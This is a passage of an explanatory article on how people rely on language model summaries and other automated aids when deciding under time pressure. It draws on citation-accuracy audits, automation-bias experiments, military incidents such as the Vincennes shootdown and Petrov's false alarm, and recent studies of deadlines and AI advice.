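# Reliance on Language Model Analysis Under Time Pressure in Live, High-Stakes Events

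## What does relying on a language model under time pressure involve?

A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that produces text in response to a request. People now use these systems during wars, market shocks and disasters to find out what is happening and what to do. Checking an answer takes much longer than the few seconds needed to get it, so people may have to act before they can check. Research on this situation comes partly from experiments with language models and partly from older work on autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids, whose findings may or may not apply to language models.

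In an invented example, a river is rising through a town at ten past two in the morning, and the duty officer at the county emergency office has ten minutes to decide whether to send buses for the people in the lowest streets, and by which road. She has forty reports: river gauge readings, police radio notes, calls from residents, photographs from social media, and a message from the operator of the dam upstream. The reports conflict. Two callers saw the embankment by the old mill give way, but a patrol that drove past saw it standing. If she spent all ten minutes reading, she would have fifteen seconds for each report and no time to think. She pastes them all into a language model that can also search the web, and a minute later she has a single page with six links at the bottom. According to the page, the embankment broke at about ten to two, the break explains the sudden rise at the lower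 gauge, the north road is open, and the buses should use it.

The officer is under time pressure because she has less time than she needs to examine the evidence properly. Even an hour would be time pressure if examining the evidence properly took a day. An older machine would have given her a single alarm or recommendation, but the language model has given her an analysis with a dozen claims of very different quality, all written in the same even tone.

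### How a model with search produces the page

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next, and further training steers it towards answers that people find useful. It composes an answer one fragment at a time, each depending on the request and on everything written so far. Its training data stops at some date, so it has general knowledge of floods but no knowledge of one that began yesterday evening. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that web search is meant to fill this gap. The system turns the request into search queries, a search engine returns web pages, and the system adds passages from those pages to the text the model works from, alongside the officer's forty reports. The model then writes the summary and attaches links.

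No step in that sequence has to confirm that the embankment broke. Miroyan and colleagues did see some models that work through intermediate steps before answering discard irrelevant pages and reorder the rest. That helps, but it only compares documents with one another and doesn't check the embankment itself. A model's fluency comes from training on text, so the sentence about the embankment would read just as smoothly if its only basis were a caller's guess.

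Links do not reliably fix this. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with search, fetched the cited pages where possible, and had another model score 761,495 pairs of sentence and source. In 30.6% of the pairs the sentence distorted its source, and in 27.1% the source was of the wrong kind for the subject, such as a personal blog behind a medical claim. gpt-5 mostly chose suitable sources but misreported them 42.3% of the time, while Claude Haiku misreported only 12.3% but relied more on unsuitable ones. The questions were not about breaking news, and the scoring model was small, though its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on samples. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of a different set of systems, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports from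 the models' own logs that GPT search models gave 24% of their answers, and Gemini models 34%, without visiting any relevant site.

Miroyan and colleagues collected over 12,000 votes comparing pairs of answers and found that people tended to prefer the answer with more citations. The association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations as for citations that supported the claim. This is a correlation, and the voters were not making decisions in an emergency. It is less clear whether fluent, confident wording in itself makes people more likely to follow a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this as a plausible worry that the studies it found had not tested directly.

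### Relying on the page and checking it

Reliance means acting on a machine's output, whether or not one trusts it. If the officer sends the buses up the north road because the page lists it as open, she relies on the page, even if she thinks poorly of the tool and uses it only because she has nothing else she can read in time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The distinction matters because a survey in which people say they distrust a tool does not show that they would act differently under time pressure. The typical experiment in the review is also far from the officer's situation, since 20 of the 22 studies selected tested novices.

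Agreement with the page is not enough to show reliance, because the officer may have settled on the north road before she read it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that common ways of measuring reliance confuse the two. One remedy is to ask for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask again. The weight of advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. If the officer guesses that 400 people need transport, the page gives 800, and she settles on 700, her weight of advice is (700 − 400) / (800 − 400), or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the page, and 1 that she adopted its figure.

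High reliance is good or bad depending on whether the model is right. Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong. For example, it reports that the north road is open when water already covers it, and the buses drive into the water. Underreliance is rejecting the model when it is right. In that case the road is open, but the officer remembers a bad summary from last month and discards this one, so the buses leave too late. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do as much harm.

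Automation bias is a narrower idea that describes how overreliance happens. In the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, machine cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The officer relies on the page instead of her own reading, which can lead to two kinds of error. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found both among experts as well as novices in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. If she sends the buses into the water because the page recommended that road, she makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. If the summary leaves out one of the forty reports, about a care home whose residents cannot walk to a bus stop, and she never sends an ambulance, she makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omissions may well be the worse error with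 a written summary, since the officer can at least see a false sentence and doubt it.

Verification means testing a claim against evidence that does not depend on the model's output, for example by radioing a patrol car on the north road rather than asking the model whether it is sure. Opening one of the six links only partly verifies a claim, because it can show whether the page represents its source accurately but not whether the source was right.

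Calibration is the match between confidence and how often one is right. If the officer felt 90% sure of such summaries on a hundred nights, and they were correct on sixty, her confidence would be badly calibrated. The same test applies to any confidence expressed in the model's summaries. Good calibration would be very useful to her, because it would help her choose which one or two claims to check in the only phone call she has time for.

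### What makes a live event different

In a live event, people make decisions while the facts are incomplete and still changing. A road may be open at 2:08 and under water at 2:18. A summary can then match its source and still be false because the facts have changed since the source was written. Studies of citation accuracy on settled questions do not measure this kind of failure.

Early reports are also often wrong, and repetition makes them seem more reliable than they are. Two callers may be neighbours who heard the same shout, and a photograph may show an earlier flood. Forty reports may come from far fewer witnesses, and a summary that treats each report as independent will overstate how well the evidence agrees. Correlated errors are mistakes that several sources or models make together because they share data, methods or inputs. They limit the value of asking a second model, which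 may well search the same pages. Some of those pages may be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 712 questions on politics, health and the environment through four AI search engines, and a detection tool classed about 16% of the distinct sources they cited as AI-generated. That figure is approximate because detection tools make mistakes.

Whether the officer is relying too much on the model depends on whether its analysis is wrong, and nobody knows that when she has to decide. Experimenters can plant an error and count how many people accept it, but the officer can only consider how often analysis like this misleads and how much harm it would do if it misled her now. The people running an inquiry six months later will know whether the analysis was wrong, and may judge her as if she had known too.

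Finally, waiting can do harm, because the water rises and the buses stand still while someone is on the radio to the patrol. In most laboratory tasks, a participant who double-checks loses only a little time, so we may learn little from such tasks about how much people check, or should check, when a delay can kill people.

### Finding facts, explaining them, recommending action

The officer's page contains a finding of fact (the north road is open), an explanation (the broken embankment caused the rise at the lower gauge) and a recommendation (to send the buses north). In the conversations that Miroyan and colleagues collected, only 19.3% of requests were factual look-ups. Most of the rest were for analysis, explanation, recommendations and similar work.

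People can miss even a simple factual error in a language model's answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 participants to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. In the last comparison, the model tended to report one car's cargo space with the seats up when the task called for seats down. Only 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search, yet both groups rated their results as about equally reliable. Nobody who got a wrong answer queried it again. The model was GPT-3.5, from 2023, and it supplied no links, so the error rate can't be assumed to hold for newer models. But the error was easy to check against the manufacturer's figures.

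An explanation contains no such figure to look up. Suppose the embankment broke and the gauge jumped. The officer can confirm both facts and the explanation can still be wrong, because the dam operator opened a gate upstream at a quarter to two. To catch the error, the officer has to think of the gate, which isn't mentioned on the page, and then find evidence that would distinguish the two causes, such as whether a gauge above the embankment also rose. The difference matters because water from an open gate may keep coming long after a breach would have drained. The claim that explanations are harder to check than figures rests on what checking requires, not on a measured comparison of how often people spot each kind of error, but it is hard to see how it could fail when minutes are short.

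There is evidence that models leave out the warnings that would prompt such a check. In a working paper, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models business statistics that showed a correlation but did not prove causation. The models named a specific rival explanation or a similar flaw in 91.7% to 100% of answers when asked for an academic examination, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for advice to a management meeting on the same statistics. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the warnings back in most answers, so the models could produce them. The six scenarios all concerned companies adopting AI, and one of the four models also scored the answers, with a human check on only 50. Still, someone with ten minutes is likely to ask "what should I do?", and a follow-up question about causes takes little time. It would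 give the officer possibilities to check, though it could not establish whether anyone opened the gate.

Any error in the facts or explanation that a recommendation is based on carries over into the recommendation. A recommendation also adds a judgement about what matters, in this case how to weigh the risk to people on the buses against the risk to people who stay, which none of the forty documents settles.

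### Does a deadline make things worse, or is that when the model helps most?

The research contains two opposed expectations. The first is that a deadline makes people defer blindly to the model. Verification takes minutes, so it is the obvious step to drop, and people in a hurry deliberate less and rely more on rules of thumb. Accepting an analysis because it looks competent is one of the easiest such rules to apply.

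The other expectation is that the model helps most when time is shortest. Nobody can read forty reports carefully in ten minutes, so without the page the officer would have only what she picked up from the eight or ten she got through. A summary with a mistake in it may well be more useful than that. With an hour, she could read everything herself, and the page might even do harm if she relied on it instead.

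Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested a situation fairly close to hers in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people a set of documents of mixed relevance and trustworthiness, and either ten or thirty minutes to write a reasoned decision. Some had a language model throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. With ten minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With thirty minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions, which suggests that they could not have told which arrangement helped them.

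That favours the more hopeful expectation, at least for the quality of reasoning about a fixed set of documents. It does not rule out blind deference, because an essay score does not measure how many people followed a false claim. The two expectations could both be true. The car buyers who used the language model had no deadline and finished in about half the time. They did as well as the others when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong. Whether the model helps the duty officer overall depends on how often models err while an event is still unfolding, how much she would have got right alone, and whether the deadline leaves no time for a check that would have caught the mistake.

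## What did earlier automation show about people with seconds or minutes to decide?

Psychologists were measuring how people use machine advice long before language models existed, often with students at simulated cockpits and X-ray screens. They knew exactly how often the machine erred and how well people did without it, and some recorded how much of the evidence people looked at before acting.

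### Why people stop looking

Suppose someone has to steer an aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. Each glance at the gauges takes a moment away from steering, where a lapse shows at once. If the system has been right fifty times in a row, a glance almost never reveals anything new, so the person looks less and less often. That is a sensible way to divide attention until the system fails, and then the person hasn't looked at the gauges recently.

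Parasuraman and Manzey give roughly this account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed the experiments on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and found that it occurred when other tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention. They argue that automation bias has partly the same cause. A person who has stopped checking the raw data will miss a problem when the machine gives no warning (an omission error) and will have nothing to check a wrong instruction against (a commission error). Even looking at the gauge may not be enough, since people can see a reading without taking it in.

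A deadline should have much the same effect as a second task, because each look at the evidence takes a larger share of the available time. The account therefore predicts that hurried people will look at less of the evidence and catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. It doesn't predict that they will trust the machine more or get worse results overall. If the machine is more accurate than a rushed person, second-guessing it less could mean fewer errors.

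### What an aid gained and lost in a flight simulator

The psychologist Linda Skitka worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center on the early experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons whenever a gauge went into the red. The gauge reset itself after ten seconds, so a slower response counted as a miss. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended what to do.

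The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had warned the students that it could fail in both ways and that their gauges and map were always accurate. The students could have caught all twelve failures by glancing at another part of the same screen.

| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
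| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figures for the two kinds of failure come from Skitka's error counts and totals by subtraction.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had to watch the gauges themselves. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about two times in three, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The "about 6" in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions to resist. Despite these errors, the group with the aid did better over the whole session. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published article, reports that people without automation outperformed those with it. It appears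 to describe the same experiment. If so, its statement is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the whole session.

The aid raised the share of correct responses from about 82% to 94% when it was right, and cut the share from about 99% to 47% when it failed. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than roughly one event in five. That estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a worse aid, and that every error does equal harm. Neither assumption would hold in an emergency, where one missed event can matter more than a hundred routine ones.

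On average, the students thought the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The students' behaviour fits the attention account better than blind faith in the aid, though the correlation can't establish causation.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Participants still made an average of 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six. Neither working in pairs, nor the on-screen prompt, nor the order to verify made a reliable difference.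 Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 for ordinary training, but it did not reduce omission errors, where people get no cue to look.

None of this tested the effect of time pressure, because everyone had the same ten-second windows.

### What happened when experimenters shortened the time

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with help from a diagnostic aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable.

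*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* recounts that Rice and Keller also reported in 2009 that people complied more with an aid when hurried. People who had enough time tended to overrule a very reliable aid and ended up less accurate than the aid alone. Time pressure reduced this underreliance, as hurried people went along with the aid and did at least as well as it did.

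A little arithmetic shows how the same change in behaviour can help or hurt. Suppose an aid is right with probability r and a person working alone is right with probability a. The person lets the aid decide a fraction f of the time, and can't tell in advance which of its answers are the good ones. Overall accuracy is then

f × r + (1 − f) × a.

Time pressure can raise f and lower a. In an invented example, an unhurried person has f = 0.6 and a = 0.8, and a hurried person has f = 0.9 and a = 0.65. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the hurried person scores 92% and the unhurried person 89%. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the hurried person scores about 61% and the unhurried person 68%. The value of checking is that someone who can recognise the aid's bad answers will beat these figures.

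People's unaided accuracy can fall steeply when they have little time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, which concerns a newer kind of automation, cites an earlier experiment in which people compared faces without help. They were right about 60% of the time when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90% of the time when they had two seconds or no limit. An aid of middling quality would have been very useful at the shortest exposure but a nuisance when people had more time.

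Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured how much people looked at, a part of the attention account that accuracy scores don't measure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) analysed how 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with five or ten seconds per bag. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second before it went grey, then uncovered it through a movable window that showed about a sixteenth of it at a time. For half of the 240 bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time marked each bag as safe or dangerous before the search began.

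People with five seconds detected weapons less well, with or without the aid. They also uncovered less of the bag when it held no weapon. This is expected, because a searcher can stop after finding a weapon but has to look everywhere to be sure there isn't one. The aid made performance worse overall. Rieger and colleagues attributed this to its moderate reliability, and an aid can hardly help people who already perform better than it does. The experiment is weak evidence about omission errors, because the aid wrongly cleared only one bag in each block of 60 and each person saw two such blocks.

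Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, again found that people searched less under time pressure, and also when they had an aid. Yet person and aid together always did worse than the aid would have done alone. People checked less of the evidence but still overruled the aid often enough to lose some of its advantage, so checking less doesn't have to mean deferring fully. This is hard to reconcile with Rice and Keller's result that hurried people did at least as well as their aid. The tasks differed, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The Berlin experiments support the prediction that hurried people check less, but the evidence that a deadline makes people follow the aid more comes mainly from Rice's group.

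### Three decisions made in minutes

Participants in laboratory studies risk a low score at most. In three military incidents, people had to decide within minutes with lives at stake. The human error, if there was one, was different in each incident.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, found that the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter.

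The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and recorded correct data. The crew had probably picked up a military identification signal from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield. After that, people heard and saw what fitted an attack. Fogarty suggested stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data as causes. The finding that Aegis had worked was convenient for the Navy, which had an expensive system to defend. The equipment did make the misreading easier, because the large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and somebody had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen during a gun battle. But the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data rather than deferring to a machine that was wrong. If they had relied more on the recorded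 altitude, they would have had a strong reason to hold fire.

The Patriot missile crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq come much closer to overreliance. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. They sent the electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. But a missile would not have replied either, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so the lack of a reply did little to show which it was. The inquiry thought that after a short delay the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft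 as its flight path changed, but the crew had a strong reason not to wait because they believed a missile was coming at them.

Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. The Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with about 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere.

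Stanislav Petrov had a little longer to decide, and he rejected the system's warning. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race, tells the story largely from Petrov's own recollections. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he was not sure. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the system was new and had flaws, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

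Knowing that Petrov was right makes his reasoning look better than it may have seemed that night. The radars could not have detected missiles that were still below the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm at first. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like and an alarm that didn't match it. Their jobs also differed, because Petrov had to report what he believed, while the Patriot crew had to fire or risk being hit.

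Under time pressure, the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data, the Patriot operators deferred to a wrong classification, and Petrov rejected a false alarm. Only the Patriot case shows overtrust in the system. We can't tell from these cases how common each response is, because historians write about disasters and narrow escapes, not about operators who accepted a correct alarm. The cases do suggest that what people expect to see matters as much as time pressure. The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack and saw one in data that showed otherwise, while Petrov's expectations helped him doubt the alarm.

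### From an alarm to a written assessment

The attention account should apply to language models too, since it doesn't depend on what kind of machine gives the advice. Our duty officer has other work to do and a tool that has usually been right, so she will probably look at fewer of the forty reports once she has a summary. She may be even more tempted to skip checking than Skitka's students were. They could check an instruction at a glance, and most of them still followed wrong ones, while she would have to find and read the right report or radio a patrol. The reasoning about relative accuracy should also apply, because being rushed will make her less accurate on her own, whatever kind of help she has.

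Other findings depend on features that a written assessment lacks. Skitka's aid covered 100 events of fixed kinds, so its errors could be counted, and it caught 94% of the events. The officer's page has no such figure, because the model may be very reliable at copying a gauge reading and poor at working out why the river rose. She would learn little about the north road from an average across all its claims. She can't get the figure from experience either. Participants in the Berlin experiment learned their score after every block of 60 bags, whereas a county may have one serious flood in a decade and never find out which sentences in the summary were false.

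An alarm also has a fixed meaning. "Gauge 3 is in the red" is either true or false, and the trained response is to press a button. A language model might write "The embankment appears to have given way", which could mean that a camera showed the breach or that one caller thought so, and two officers may reasonably respond to it differently. The standard measures of commission and omission error are hard to apply to such sentences, because an experimenter has to decide whether a misleading emphasis counts as an error and whether leaving out the care home counts as one omission or several.

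Skitka's students had accurate gauges beside the aid, and the *Vincennes* crew had accurate altitude readings. The forty reports are a less reliable check, because some of them are wrong. A model that summarised the spoken reports aboard the *Vincennes* without the radar data might well have written a fluent paragraph about a descending fighter. With the radar data, it might have reported that the aircraft was climbing. Nobody has tested this, but the example illustrates why the source of a model's input matters as much as the quality of its writing.

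A written assessment has room for reasons and disagreements, which an alarm does not. The Patriot display gave its crew a classification. The officer's page could have included both the two callers' reports that they saw the embankment fail and the patrol's later report that it was standing. She would then have known what to ask the patrol, but the page left out the patrol's report.

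## Does time pressure make people follow AI advice more?

Time pressure makes people follow AI advice more in some experimental setups but not in others. In the newer experiments, participants get a single answer from an AI system, such as a percentage, a medicine or the solution to a puzzle, and experimenters vary how long they have to use it. Pathologists moved their estimates slightly further towards the AI's when they had ten seconds per image than when they had no limit. Online volunteers followed bad advice much more often when a timer was running, at least when the advice was on the screen from the start. But when people had to open a chatbot and ask, a deadline made them no more likely to open it or to follow its answer.

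A single answer is much simpler than the page of analysis that the duty officer received. But the experimenter knows whether the answer is right, and so can tell whether following the AI more leads people into error.

### When following more is sensible

As before, the weight of advice is (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, her weight of advice is 0.5.

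Whether 0.5 is too much depends on the truth. If the real figure is 40%, she should have moved further, and if it is 20%, she shouldn't have moved at all. She can't know which, so it is fairer to ask what weight would serve her best over many images. Call the typical size of her own errors s and the typical size of the AI's errors t. If neither leans in one direction and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises her average squared error is

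s² / (s² + t²).

If a person and the AI are both typically off by 10 points, the best weight for her to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If a countdown makes her typically off by 15 points while the AI is still off by 10, the best weight rises to 225 / 325, or about 0.69. A hurried person who follows the AI more may have correctly noticed that she is doing worse than usual.

People tend to give outside advice too little weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, when about 50% would generally have been sensible. A deadline that pushed them from 30% to 50% would improve their judgement. To find overreliance, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

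### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach's group asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. These estimates matter because some genetic tests are reliable only if enough of the sample is tumour, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-detection program, not a language model, and it was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

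Average reliance was slightly higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48; p = 0.017, meaning a difference at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time if the countdown had no effect). On an image where the pathologist and the AI started 20 points apart, the pathologist would move about 10.8 points towards the AI with the countdown and 9.6 without it.

The countdown did not increase the number of times the AI misled someone. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (about 7%), a person who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Of these cases, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without. In another 29 cases, a person followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk when the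 AI was wrong must have been higher.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made these errors more severe, because the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, which varied very widely. The standard error of the difference, roughly calculated from the published figures, is about 6 points, so the 8.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. They did not test the difference for significance, and the claim deserves less weight than its place in the abstract suggests.

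With the AI's help, participants' average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some of the improvement may be practice, since the round with the AI always came second. Relying somewhat more on the AI under the countdown seems reasonable. If the AI's errors were about as large as those of an unhurried pathologist, the formula above would put the best weight on its advice at 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. This increase closely matches the observed one, but the match is partly luck because it depends on the assumption about the AI's errors.

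There is a problem with the measure itself. The ordinary weight of advice can fall below 0 or go above 1, so the researchers used a variant that cannot:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. Suppose the pathologist starts at 20%, sees the AI's 40%, and drops to 10%. Her weight of advice is −0.5, because she moved away from the AI. But her score on the variant is 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25, as if she had partly followed it.

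This matters because two weeks passed between the estimates, and a pathologist who judges the same image twice will often give two different figures. The variant counts that difference as reliance. If haste makes estimates more erratic, measured reliance can rise without anyone giving the AI more weight. A second analysis, which does account for direction, also found more weight on the AI's figure under the countdown (0.48 compared with 0.41) and less on the person's own first estimate (0.50 compared with 0.57). But an erratic first estimate would predict the final one less well, and the AI's figure, which tracks the truth to some extent, would then seem to matter more. A comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much of the change was noise and how many of the 38 reversals would have happened without advice.

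*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, gives the averages as 0.49 and 0.55 (p < 0.01). It covers the same 28 people and 560 judgements as the later paper, so it is not a replication. The later analysis leaves out cases in which all three estimates were identical, which may explain why the numbers differ slightly.

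### Puzzles with a chatbot on the side

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone uses a tool, such as a calculator, as part of their own reasoning. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

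The first study had no deadline. Of 359 people solving puzzles in a laboratory, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation. People with access opened the chatbot on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave the same answer as the chatbot 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

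The 80% figure probably overstates how much people relied on the chatbot, because the planted errors were ones people tend to make unaided. Someone who answered "ten cents" after the chatbot did might have given that answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% measures the harm better, and it is smaller than the gain when the chatbot was right. At those rates, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time. That threshold is very low because people do so badly on these puzzles alone.

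The second study had 485 participants, about 70% of them online. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which measured how well people did without it. Shaw and Nave gave 228 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 as long as they liked. The researchers expected the deadline to increase reliance on the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
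| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy of regular users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

(Regular users are the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice.)

The deadline made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them use the chatbot or follow its advice more. Only the unhurried people followed the chatbot's right answers somewhat more often than its wrong ones. If this difference between the groups is real, the deadline removed what little ability people had to tell good advice from bad, but it could be chance (p = 0.10). Running out of time may also have affected the figures, because Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered puzzle as wrong, and someone who spent 25 seconds typing a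 question and reading the reply may have had no time left to enter the answer.

Without a time limit, regular users scored 33 points above the baseline, the puzzle that everyone solved alone, when the chatbot was right and about 27 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. With 30 seconds, they scored 39 points above the baseline when it was right and about 21 below when it was wrong. The chatbot would therefore have to be right about 44% of the time to be worth using without a limit, but only about 35% of the time with the 30-second limit. This comparison is rough because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't, but it fits the idea that a mediocre aid becomes more useful as people's own performance drops.

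One result suggests that time pressure does make people follow AI advice more. Shaw and Nave pooled all three of their studies and looked at the puzzles on which someone opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer. The odds that people followed the wrong answer, instead of rejecting it and solving the puzzle, were about three times as high under the deadline, but the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). The share of cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle fell from about 18% without a deadline to 6% with one, while the share in which they rejected it but still failed rose from about 6% to 14%. By subtraction, the share in which they followed the chatbot rose only from about 76% to 80%. (These shares don't quite match the table, perhaps because the two analyses treat unanswered puzzles differently.) People under the deadline seem to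 have doubted the chatbot almost as often, but had too little time to find the correct answer.

### Advice before or after a first answer

The clearest increase in overreliance appears in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024). Online volunteers chose medicines for imaginary alien patients by applying a set of rules to each patient's symptoms. Each patient had a best medicine, worth 1 point, and a less effective one, worth half a point. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also showed one step of its reasoning, which the volunteers could check against the rules on the screen.

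Some participants saw the recommendation together with the patient. Others chose a medicine first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. A third group got no advice, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three arrangements. Time pressure came from two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one counting down a suggested 60 seconds per patient. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

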